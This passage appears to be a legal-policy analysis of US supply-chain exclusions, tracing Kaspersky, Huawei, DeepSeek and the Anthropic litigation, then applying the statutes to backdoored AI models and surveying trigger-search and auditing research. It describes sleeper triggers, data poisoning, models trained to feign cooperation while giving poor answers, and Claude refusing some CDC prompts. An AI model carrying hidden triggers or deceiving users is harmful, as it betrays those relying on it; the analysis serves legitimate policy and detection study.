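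In June 2024 the Commerce Department went much further and barred Kaspersky from selling antivirus and cybersecurity software to anyone in the United States. The ban on new sales began on July 20, and the ban on updates for existing customers followed on September 29. Commerce again cited Russia's jurisdiction over the company and the software's access to customers' data, and added that Kaspersky could install malicious software or withhold updates. The company had offered to let an independent party verify its products, but Commerce did not think this would reduce the risk enough. Kaspersky called the concerns theoretical and closed its American business.

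### Huawei and ZTE

Section 889 of the fiscal 2019 defense act bars federal agencies from buying equipment or services that rely on telecoms equipment from Huawei or ZTE. It also covers video surveillance equipment from three other Chinese companies. Since August 2020 it has also barred agencies from contracting with companies that use any of this equipment, even in work unrelated to the government.

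Much of the public case against Huawei and ZTE came from a 2012 investigation by the House intelligence committee. The committee complained that neither company would fully explain its relations with the Chinese government and Communist Party, and concluded that the United States could not trust them to be free of state influence. It did not try to examine their products for vulnerabilities, which it considered beyond its expertise. A 2017 Chinese law requiring organizations to support state intelligence work strengthened the case.

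Section 889 exempts equipment that cannot route or read users' data. Congress was therefore concerned with what the equipment could access as well as who made it.

The British government did examine the products. From 2010 a center in Banbury, which Huawei funded and British intelligence oversaw, inspected the company's source code and equipment. In 2019 its oversight board reported serious and systematic defects in Huawei's software engineering. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. The inspectors had also struggled to confirm that the source code they read was the code running in British networks. After years of privileged access, they could say that the equipment was badly made but could neither show sabotage nor rule it out, and an AI model would be harder to inspect.

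In February 2020, American officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that Huawei could secretly enter mobile networks through interfaces meant for law enforcement. Huawei denied it, and the officials did not publish their evidence. This was the closest the government came to a public technical accusation, but by then Section 889 had been law for a year and a half.

Huawei challenged Section 889 in a federal court in Texas, also calling it a bill of attainder. The court rejected the challenge in February 2020, reasoning that Congress could decide how the government spends its money and that Huawei had no constitutional right to federal contracts. As with Kaspersky, the government won without having to prove anything about a particular product.

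### Acronis

In September 2025 the Director of National Intelligence issued the first public order under the Council process. It excluded Acronis, a Swiss maker of backup and cybersecurity software, from purchases by the intelligence agencies and from certain highly classified systems. This was the only such public order reported by spring 2026.

The published notice named the company and the purchases the order covered, but did not give the evidence. Commentators pointed to the Russian origins of Acronis's founder, who has since become a citizen of Singapore. Backup software also copies everything a customer wants to keep, so it would raise a concern about access similar to the one about Kaspersky. Both explanations are guesses. The order shows that officials can exclude a company from an allied or neutral country without publishing their case, though the supplier has a right to more information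 than the public.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and the US Navy told its personnel within days not to use it, citing security and ethical concerns about its origin and use. NASA, the Commerce Department and several states followed with bans.

The concern was mostly about data. DeepSeek stated in its privacy policy that it stored users' information, including what they typed, on servers in China. In late January the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database, including chat histories, open to anyone on the internet. A week later the Associated Press reported that researchers had found code in the website's login process that could send information to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company that US regulators had already barred from operating in the country. These technical findings concerned the website and servers around the model and did not require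 examining its weights.

The flow of user data to China is a good reason to keep soldiers off DeepSeek's website, but a much weaker reason to ban R1 itself. R1 is an open-weight model, so the Department could run it on its own isolated computers, where nothing a user typed would reach China. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity showed that R1 could be used without DeepSeek's service by publishing a version it had retrained to answer questions on topics censored in China, and serving it from outside China.

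The fiscal 2026 defense act bans the Defense Department from using any model developed by DeepSeek, wherever it runs. That scope makes sense if the worry is a backdoor in the weights, but Congress did not require a finding that one existed. An April 2025 report by the House committee on competition with China covered DeepSeek's data collection, its ties to the state, and its models' censorship in line with Chinese propaganda. Government testers later found other weaknesses in the models, though a weakness is not the same as sabotage. The ban therefore rests mainly on Chinese control and data flows, with the models' behavior as a supporting reason.

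### Anthropic before the exclusion

The Department had vetted Anthropic closely before excluding it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The Department gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. It began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, in March 2025, and awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million that July.

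Anthropic's usage policy for the Department allowed work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025, while Anthropic and the Department were discussing putting Claude on the Department's GenAI.mil platform, the Department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

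Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet handle lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. The Department held that the military and the law should decide how it fights, and that no vendor should have a veto. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, later said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

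Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Department would designate the company a supply chain risk unless it accepted the clause by 5 p.m. on February 27. He also raised the opposite possibility of using the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused the clause on February 26. He had repeatedly offered to help the Department switch suppliers if it wanted to.

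### The posts and the two designations

In a Truth Social post on the afternoon of February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for the Department and other agencies that relied on it. He accused the company of trying to strong-arm the military. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do commercial business with Anthropic, but that the company would keep serving the Department for up to six months.

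Section 889 restricts contractors about as broadly as Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity did, but Congress passed Section 889 as law. The government later conceded in court that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban.

The formal designations under Sections 3252 and 4713 followed on March 3, and Anthropic received the letters the next day. On March 5 the Department's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Other agencies had already begun cutting off Claude after Trump's post. As of September 2026, Anthropic was the only American company to have received such a designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

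The two sides stayed in contact. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about draft contract language and wrote that "we are very close here". In April, Anthropic briefed officials on its new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it, according to news reports. Anthropic's supporters take this as evidence that the government never really feared sabotage. A more charitable reading is that officials still wanted a useful product on terms they could accept.

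### The evidence against Anthropic

The main document behind the Section 3252 designation was a four-page memo that Michael finished on March 2. He argued that AI models are easy to manipulate, and that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. He called the model a black box that "could contain hidden biases or backdoors". His stated grounds for distrust were Anthropic's contract demands, its statements to the press and an occasion when its leadership had questioned Claude's use in a military operation.

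The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that nothing in the administrative record explained how such a backdoor would work. Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that once it delivered the model to the Department or a contractor, it could not see the Department's prompts, alter the weights or shut the model down. To change Claude, Anthropic had to train a new version, which cloud providers and the Department would test before anyone used it.

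The government then shifted its argument. On March 17, Michael said in a declaration that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. A week later he discussed only the danger from updates, and by the summer the government's lawyers were describing the threat as a poisoned future version. This danger is more plausible, and the Department's tests might well miss it. But the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model. Anthropic differed from other suppliers in that the Department had lost trust in it.

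The D.C. Circuit pointed to the more concrete fact that Anthropic not only sets contract terms but also trains some restrictions into Claude, such as a refusal to help make biological or chemical weapons. These restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once, and the dispute over the overseas operation left the Department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

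The California court discussed one refusal at length. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggested that the agency suspected malice. Amodei had told the Department before the exclusion that Anthropic did not object to the use in the overseas operation.

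Unlike the officials who excluded Kaspersky or Huawei, the Department had evidence of how the product, Claude, behaved. But the behavior was a refusal, which the user can see as it happens. An officer whose AI assistant declines to plan a shipment knows to plan it some other way, but would have no such warning if the assistant gave a false ammunition count. Refusals can still be dangerous in combat, where there may be no time to find an alternative, and a buyer can reasonably reject a model because of them. However, they are weak evidence that the supplier would secretly sabotage the model.

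### The Anthropic litigation

Anthropic filed both lawsuits on March 9. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the Section 3252 designation and the February directives on March 26. Her order did not require the Department to keep using Claude. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, on April 2, and that court put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

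The D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the Section 4713 exclusion while it considered the case. It was reluctant to manage how the Department obtained AI during an active military conflict, and saw the likely harm to Anthropic as mainly financial. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at the May 19 argument, Anthropic's lawyer said the government could just decline to buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs. In early June the Department reconsidered the exclusion, as the urgent route requires, and reaffirmed it. Anthropic challenged that decision too, and the court combined the two challenges.

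On August 27, Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it due process and misused Section 3252. She set aside the designation and Hegseth's ban on commercial activity, and barred agencies from carrying out Trump's directive. The Department could still lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. Days later it told the D.C. Circuit that her ruling did not help Anthropic in that court because the two designations were distinct actions, as MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reported.

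The D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 exclusion on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Department's conclusion and rejected the constitutional claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

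That request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed panel rulings for the executive branch. In California, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the appeal against the March injunction as still open in mid-October. It listed no appeal against the August judgment, but the government normally has 60 days to file one, and about a week remained. For now, the Section 4713 exclusion stands, but the Section 3252 designation does not.

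### Control, access and trust

| Supplier | Main public grounds | Planted function publicly shown | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | Russian ties and law; broad access to computers | No | D.C. Circuit upheld the ban by Congress and did not judge the directive |
| Huawei and ZTE | Chinese ties and law; access to network traffic | No | Texas court upheld Section 889 |
| Acronis | Not published | No | No published ruling |
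| DeepSeek | Chinese control; data sent to China; some concern about censorship | No | No published ruling |
| Anthropic | Refused contract term; loss of trust; restrictions trained into Claude | No | Section 3252 designation set aside; Section 4713 exclusion upheld |

Some of these decisions may have had classified evidence behind them. But the government could act without public proof of sabotage because the grounds it gave are easier to establish. Russian and Chinese intelligence laws are public, and an engineer can describe what an antivirus program has access to without finding anything wrong with the program. An exclusion is also meant to prevent harm, so it would make little sense to require the Department to wait until a hostile state had used its access.

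The argument from access applies poorly to AI models. Kaspersky's software needed a constant connection to the company, which could change the software daily. A model on the Department's own isolated network has no such connection, so its supplier can't change it without delivering new weights. The remaining danger is that the weights were already compromised on delivery, and the earlier exclusions offer almost no guidance on how to prove that. The government can exclude a Chinese developer on the grounds of foreign control, but it has to trust an American one unless it has evidence about the model or about a particular person who tampered with it.

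Courts have deferred more to Congress's exclusion decisions than to the executive branch's. In March 2021 a federal judge blocked the Defense Department from treating the phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company. The Department had based the listing largely on an award to Xiaomi's founder and the company's investments in 5G and AI, and it dropped the listing two months later. In the more recent case of Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, the D.C. Circuit found procedural errors but left the Department's designation in force, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted.

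The closest precedent for a real backdoor is the 2020 SolarWinds hack, after which the government treated the company as a victim and did not ban it. Russian hackers broke into SolarWinds, a Texas software company, and hid malicious code in updates to its network management product, Orion. About 18,000 customers installed the updates, and the hackers went on to compromise several federal agencies. On December 13, 2020, Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency ordered civilian agencies to disconnect the affected versions. It later let agencies with unaffected systems keep using Orion if they installed a clean update.

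This worked because investigators could identify the malicious code and the affected versions, and SolarWinds could supply a clean version. If the Department found that an outsider had planted a backdoor in the ammunition assistant, it would have good reason to follow the same course. But the supplier might be unable to show that a retrained model was clean, and the Department would then have to decide whether to exclude a company that had done nothing wrong.

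## Deciding whether a hidden behavior is a supply chain risk

Whether the Department can exclude a blameless supplier depends on how Sections 3252 and 4713 define supply chain risk. The two definitions are worded slightly differently, which helps explain why Anthropic won in one court and lost in the other, but neither court had to decide how the definition before it applies to a backdoor.

### The two definitions

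Each definition has four parts: an actor, an act, an object that the actor interferes with, and an aim.

| Part | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Act | Sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", "extract data" or "otherwise manipulate" |
| Object | The design, integrity, production, distribution, installation, operation or maintenance of a national security system | The same stages, plus disposal and retirement, for information technology products generally |
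| Aim | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" the system's function, use or operation | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" the product's function, use or operation, or the information on it |

An AI model easily fits the third part, because training is part of designing and producing a model, and copying the weights to a customer's servers is part of distributing and installing it. Both definitions can therefore cover an engineer who tampers with the training data and someone who swaps the weights in transit, though Section 3252 applies only if the model goes into a national security system.

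Both definitions cover the risk that someone "may" interfere, so the Department does not have to find a finished backdoor before it acts. The person who interferes does not have to be the supplier, though the exclusion still applies to the supplier.

Section 3252 does not define "adversary". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted 2012 instructions in which the Department described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". "Other hostile elements" could include a domestic saboteur.

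An "unwanted function" is presumably one that the buyer does not want. That would cover both a false stock count and a refusal that the supplier announced in advance, so only the word "maliciously" can distinguish them. In law, malice usually means deliberate wrongdoing without a good excuse. It does not require hatred of the victim, so an engineer who falsified the stock count for money would have acted maliciously.

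The words "so as to" in both definitions are ambiguous. They could mean that the actor must intend to disrupt the product, or only that disruption must result. A spy who plants a backdoor would usually satisfy either reading, but disruption that nobody intended would satisfy only the second.

### Judge Lin's reading of Section 3252

In the memo behind the Section 3252 designation, Emil Michael argued that Anthropic's contract terms would give the company "an operational veto" over the military, and that this met the legal definition of a supply chain risk. Judge Lin disagreed, holding that the text "is directed at covert acts or hacks", not at positions a company takes openly about contract terms. She also cited a Senate report from 2010, when Congress was drafting the power. The senators were worried about "counterfeit or malicious code and other defects introduced by suppliers", and a company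 that argues for usage limits in contract negotiations does none of this.

The Department also argued, as a fallback, that a company that criticized it in the press and questioned a military operation might turn to sabotage if it did not get its way. This fits the statute better than the argument about a veto, because sabotage would be covert. But Lin found that nothing connected the evidence to the predicted sabotage. Anthropic had insisted on its limits openly, and the person who asked about the operation had taken no further action.

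Lin was willing to defer to the Department on national security, but she saw no "articulable basis" for suspecting covert sabotage. That does not sound like a demanding standard, and a test in which the ammunition assistant gave false figures after a certain date would come much closer to meeting it than anything in the record in Anthropic's case. But that record contained almost no technical evidence, so her order gives little guidance on how much evidence would be enough.

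She was equally firm that a technology supplier does not become a potential "adversary" by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on its terms. If it did, the Secretary could exclude any company he found too arrogant or too difficult to trust, and the limits Congress put on the power would mean nothing. She found further support in Section 3252's procedure, which leaves out the advance notice and hearing that a contractor facing debarment would get, presumably because Congress was thinking mostly of foreign actors who have no right to them.

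Under Lin's reasoning, the Department could probably treat an American company as an adversary if it had real grounds to suspect the company of secretly sabotaging its model. She did not hold that an adversary must be foreign.

### The majority's reading of Section 4713

Six months after the Department sent its letters, the D.C. Circuit majority read the other definition much more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under Section 3252, whose definition it considered narrower. In the majority's view, both rulings could be right because Congress had used different words in the two definitions.

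The majority relied mainly on the verbs "manipulate" and "deny". It took "manipulate" to mean "skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "decline to grant or allow", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that opposes the ruling. Neither meaning involves a bad motive. A supplier that trains a model to refuse certain tasks is controlling the product's design and withholding a function from the user. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but thought they made no difference, since the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

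The wording offers some support for this. When Congress wrote Section 4713 in 2018, it could have copied the older definition, but it replaced "an adversary" with "any person" and "subvert" with "manipulate". It attached "maliciously" to only one of the listed acts, and not to "extract data", which a company could do to a customer for ordinary commercial reasons. Section 4713 also gives suppliers notice and a chance to respond, which makes it more plausible that Congress expected agencies to use it against companies that have constitutional rights.

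The Department's case depended on how Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude. Anthropic disables particular tasks and also trains the model to follow a written constitution. The D.C. Circuit quoted Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, describing the constitution as a set of principles, "like balancing helpfulness against harm avoidance". Principles are harder for a buyer to plan around than a list of banned tasks, because the model applies them to situations the parties didn't foresee when they signed the contract, and a future version might apply them differently.

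At the May argument, Judge Katsas told Anthropic's lawyer that, setting aside the heated rhetoric and the idea of a real-time kill switch, the Department would still have one worry, that the model "is unpredictable." Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) also reports that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines." Anthropic replied in the case that it had no back door or kill switch. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the Department could not keep using old versions forever.

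The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the government. It argued that a vendor's power to withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology can create an operational risk even if the vendor has no intention of sabotage. This is hard to dispute as a point about military planning, because software that stops helping in the middle of an operation hurts the commander whatever the supplier's reasons. But the existence of such a risk doesn't show that Congress meant agencies to handle it by exclusion.

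The majority's reasoning also has a gap, because Anthropic had not trained the two disputed limits, on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, into the Department's version of Claude. Lin found that the limits existed only in the contract and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The refusals that the majority cited concerned other tasks. The majority called the core of the dispute "contractual" when it rejected Anthropic's free speech claim, in a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The contract limits suggest a manipulated product only if one expects Anthropic to train them into a later version. That worry is reasonable given how the company works, but a buyer could have tested for it.

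### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Henderson read "manipulate" in light of the verbs before it. Courts often interpret a general word at the end of a list this way. A sign that bans "knives, guns and other dangerous items" from a courtroom, for example, probably does not ban hot coffee. The list in Section 4713 begins with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so Henderson concluded that "otherwise manipulate" covers only similar conduct, namely "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means" (as quoted by CCIA). Anthropic's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was neither subversive nor deceptive.

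On this view, when Congress wrote "any person" it expanded whose conduct the law covers, but not the kinds of conduct. Criminals, insiders and foreign spies can all sabotage a product, and under the 2018 wording an agency does not have to decide which of them counts as an adversary. That does not mean the agency can exclude a company that has sabotaged nothing and shows no sign of wanting to.

The repetition of "manipulate" in Section 4713 also supports Henderson. The section covers a person who may manipulate a product's design so as to manipulate its function, which fairly describes engineering if both verbs just mean skillful control. The majority's defenders can reply that even under a broad definition the power is limited, because the agency head must also find the exclusion necessary to protect national security. But Anthropic objected in its rehearing petition that the ruling gives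 the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

Henderson also looked at the legislative history and concluded that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors". The timing supports her, since Congress passed the law at the end of 2018, a few months after it restricted Huawei and in the same year that its ban on Kaspersky took effect. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, agrees with her and criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. He accepts that legislative history cannot settle a case by itself, but notes that Supreme Court justices with different approaches to interpretation have recently been willing to look beyond the text, even though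 some observers expected courts to stop using legislative history altogether.

But the history is weaker evidence than it may seem, because legislators often write a broad law in response to a narrow problem. A concern about Russian and Chinese companies also does not explain why they chose the words "any person". The majority's reading is the law for Section 4713 unless the full court rehears the case and decides otherwise.

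### Six cases

The Anthropic rulings directly apply to only one of the six cases below, disclosed refusals. The answers for the other five are predictions. They assume that the model is meant for a national security system, so that Section 3252 could apply, and that the Department has good evidence of the facts.

| Case | Section 3252, Lin's reading | Section 4713, Henderson's reading | Section 4713, majority's reading |
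|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile state orders a trigger | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A rogue employee plants a backdoor | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| An outsider poisons an innocent supplier's data | Yes if a hostile state did it, otherwise doubtful | Yes if the outsider meant to corrupt models | Yes |
| The supplier discloses that its model refuses some tasks | No | No | Yes |
| The model writes worse code on politically sensitive topics | Only if someone intended it | Only if someone intended it | Probably |
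| Nobody intended the sleeper behavior | No | No | Unclear |

Congress clearly had the state-ordered trigger in mind. If a hostile government makes the supplier of the ammunition assistant plant the March 2028 trigger, the supplier may have obeyed out of fear and wished the Department no harm. The supplier's motive does not matter, because the government is the actor and wanted to disrupt the supply of ammunition. A friendly government would be a harder case under Section 3252. If an ally secretly had the assistant copy officers' questions to the ally's servers, a court might hesitate to call that ally an adversary. Section 4713 avoids this problem because it covers any person who may extract data.

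The rogue employee may intend sabotage without having a bad motive. Suppose an engineer who objects to cluster munitions secretly trains the assistant to report that every depot has run out of them. Even if the engineer is acting on conscience, this is sabotage, and it is subversive and deceptive, so Henderson's reading covers it. Whether the engineer is an "adversary" under Section 3252 is less certain. The "other hostile elements" in the Department's 2012 instructions could well include someone who secretly works against the military from inside a supplier, and an engineer recruited by a foreign state would clearly be an adversary. The company's best argument would be that it has since fired the engineer, so nobody there now poses a risk. That might keep its future models from being excluded, but not the one the engineer trained.

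When an outsider poisons public text and the supplier unknowingly trains on it, the supplier's innocence is no defense under either definition, because the intent can be the poisoner's. But poisoners often have no particular victim in mind. Pliny the Liberator, whose text in public code repositories ended up in DeepSeek R1's training data, wasn't trying to degrade a military system. If a hobbyist's text later disrupted the ammunition assistant, a court that read "so as to" as requiring a purpose might find that nobody had targeted the assistant. Section 3252 would pose a further problem, because the hobbyist would have to count as an adversary.

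Excluding one supplier would do little to reduce the risk if the same poisoned text went into several companies' models. This is another difficulty, because both statutes require the Department to find that exclusion is necessary to reduce the risk.

The courts disagree most sharply about disclosed refusals. If the supplier's documents state that the assistant will not plan shipments of cluster munitions, Lin and Henderson would both treat this as an honest limit on the product. Under the majority's reading, the supplier has manipulated the design to deny a function. Refusals that the supplier built in but disclosed only vaguely are harder to judge. A company might publish the general principles it trains into a model without saying that they will sometimes lead it to reject requests for targeting data. This is probably not deception if the model refuses openly, because the officer can see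 what has happened. But if the supplier trained the model to appear to cooperate while giving deliberately poor answers, all three readings should cover that, even if the supplier's motives were good.

In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek R1 was more likely to produce insecure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects such as Tibet or Falun Gong. CrowdStrike did not conclude that anyone had planned this, and suggested that training the model to follow the Chinese government's line on such subjects might have damaged its coding as a side effect. On that theory, the developer intended the censorship but not the security holes. The Department would then have no case based on the code itself under Lin's and Henderson's readings, though it could still argue that the Chinese state might order real sabotage later. The majority's reading probably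 covers the insecure code, because the developer deliberately shaped the model's behavior on these subjects and the damage followed.

Congress has already banned DeepSeek's models from the Department, so no official needs to settle this for R1. But the same pattern could appear in a model from a company that no ban covers. If an American developer had trained its model to avoid partisan arguments, hardly anyone would suspect sabotage, even if the test results were similar.

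In the last case, the ammunition assistant miscounts scheduled deliveries by accident. Even if the definition doesn't require intent, it still requires a person who does something, so it doesn't clearly cover this case. The majority was ruling on a company that knew what it was training its model to refuse. To cover an accident, a court would have to go further and hold that ordinary training counts as manipulation whenever the result disrupts the product. Katsas's remark about unpredictable models suggests he might be open to this, but he made it in a question at a hearing, so it isn't a holding.

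Michael's memo also raised an unintended danger he called "drift", in which Claude might degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. A delivered model does not change, but a new version could be worse than the old one. The Department would then have a defective product, like a faulty radio.

An accidental flaw can become a deliberate threat if someone finds out about it. Suppose a hostile state learned that the assistant counts any delivery with a certain form number as received, and began slipping false forms into the system. The flaw would still be accidental, but the state would be subverting the system's operation, which both definitions cover. The case against Kaspersky was similar because Homeland Security feared that Russia would exploit the software's normal functions. However, almost every complex product has flaws that someone could exploit, so the argument is only persuasive if the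 Department can say who is likely to exploit this one and how they would get access to it.

### What each reading costs

Requiring intent would make exclusion hard to use even when the technical evidence is strong. Testers can show that the assistant overstates stock after a certain date, but to tell sabotage from an accident, the Department would usually need evidence from outside the model, such as training records or a report from an intelligence source. A careful adversary would leave little such evidence. Without it, the Department could stop using the assistant itself, but might not be able to rely on either statute to keep the assistant out of other contractors' systems.

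Because both definitions concern a risk, this is less of an obstacle than it would be in a criminal trial. The Department needs good grounds for thinking that someone may have planted the behavior, or may do so in the next version, but it does not have to prove that a particular person planted it.

Without an intent requirement, the Department could act on the behavior itself and decide who was to blame later. That is attractive when a model's false answer could get soldiers killed. But suppliers routinely limit their products. A drone maker may program its aircraft not to take off near an airport, and a software company may disable a program when the license runs out. Each controls a product's design in a way that denies the user a function. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. The majority answered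 that the Department had an essential need and a real doubt about whether Claude would meet it. That answer may be sound for that case, but it leaves the next supplier unsure which limits are safe.

The majority's reading also weakens suppliers' incentive to disclose hidden behavior. The Department wants suppliers to report anything odd they notice about their models, because a supplier's own staff are often the most likely to notice it. If an announced refusal can support an exclusion just as well as a concealed one, a supplier has a reason to describe its model's limits vaguely or to avoid looking for them. This reduces the benefit of being honest, and it doesn't affect dishonest suppliers, who would not have disclosed a backdoor anyway.

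Protecting everything a supplier discloses would not be quite right either, because a company under a hostile government could build in a damaging restriction and call it a safety feature. Disclosure at least lets the Department refuse the product, or test how far the restriction goes, before anyone depends on it. Disclosure helps less when the model reaches the Department inside another contractor's software, because the people who read the disclosure may not be those who use the model.

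An official who uses Section 4713 today can rely on the majority's reading. But the full court may still adopt Henderson's, so an exclusion will be safer if it satisfies her reading too. An exclusion based on a refusal that the supplier has published cannot do so, but one based on a suspected backdoor often can, because the behavior is hidden and the official then has to show that a person probably hid it.

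Congress could also write a definition that depends on concealment, covering anyone who knowingly hides a harmful behavior from the buyer, whatever the reason. This would cover the state's trigger and the engineer acting on conscience, and it would leave published refusals to ordinary contract negotiations. It would also cover a supplier that accidentally discovered the mistake in the ammunition count and decided to keep quiet. A supplier that never knew about the mistake would fall outside the definition, and the Department would have to treat the mistake like any other defect, by demanding a repair or ending the contract.

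## Testing a model for hidden behavior

How much testers can find out about the ammunition assistant depends on what the supplier gives them. With only prompt access, they can ask questions and read the answers, as any customer can. With the weights, they can also run the model on their own computers, follow its internal calculations and retrain copies of it. If they also have the training data and records, they can look for the poisoned text and find out who added it.

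An official needs to know both a test's detection rate, which is the share of backdoored models it finds, and its false-positive rate, which is the share of clean models it flags. Many studies report only the detection rate. Most methods also require the tester to already know something about the attack, such as what harm the attacker wants to cause.

### The limits of ordinary testing

If the trigger is a string of three tokens and the model has a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, possible triggers. A tester who tried a thousand per second would need almost 4,000 years to try them all. The tester would also have to recognize the payload. If the payload is a false figure for the number of shells in stock, the tester can't tell that it is false until someone counts the shells.

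Testers therefore try a sample. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on the failure rate with 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3/n

A million test prompts without a failure therefore show that the model fails on at most about 3 prompts in a million, but only for prompts like those tested. If every test prompt has a date in 2027, the assistant's true failure rate on such prompts is zero, and the testers learn nothing about how it behaves on prompts dated March 2028. Testing random strings hardly helps, because a million random three-token strings have about a 1 in 125 million chance of including one particular trigger.

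Backdoored models sometimes produce their payload without the trigger. In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026), researchers gave 75 backdoored models 1,000 prompts each without the trigger. Of these, 59 never produced the payload, and none produced it more than five times. Most of these outputs came from the same few prompts, such as requests to decode a cipher, so a tester who didn't use those prompts would probably have seen nothing.

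Finding a trigger is often easier than the number of possible triggers suggests, because many backdoors also respond to inexact versions of their trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) gave backdoored models random fragments of their five-token trigger. In one very small model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. If one token is enough, the tester has 50,000 candidates to try instead of 125 trillion. Other models needed more of the trigger, and an attacker can train a model to ignore inexact versions.

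### Searching with prompts only

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of search on some of the roughly 800 backdoored models they had built, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion weights. In many of them the trigger was the word "pls", which made the model answer harmful requests or label them safe. The researchers made a list of about 24,000 candidate tokens that deliberately included the true trigger, added each one to about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often the harmful behavior appeared. The true trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. A tester who didn't know the trigger could make sure it was among the candidates by trying the model's whole vocabulary, but only if the trigger was a single token.

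The search also produced many false leads. On one model, the typical random token got harmful answers 53% of the time, and on another, 97% of the tokens made the model label dangerous requests as safe. These strings are jailbreaks, inputs that get around a model's safety training although nobody planted them. A high score therefore shows that a tester can bring out a behavior, but not that someone planted it. Hughes and colleagues add that a model this easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself, and a buyer would have good reason to reject it anyway.

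The testers also had to know what harm to look for. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) dropped that requirement in *AuditBench*. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. The researchers counted a run as a success if any guess was right.

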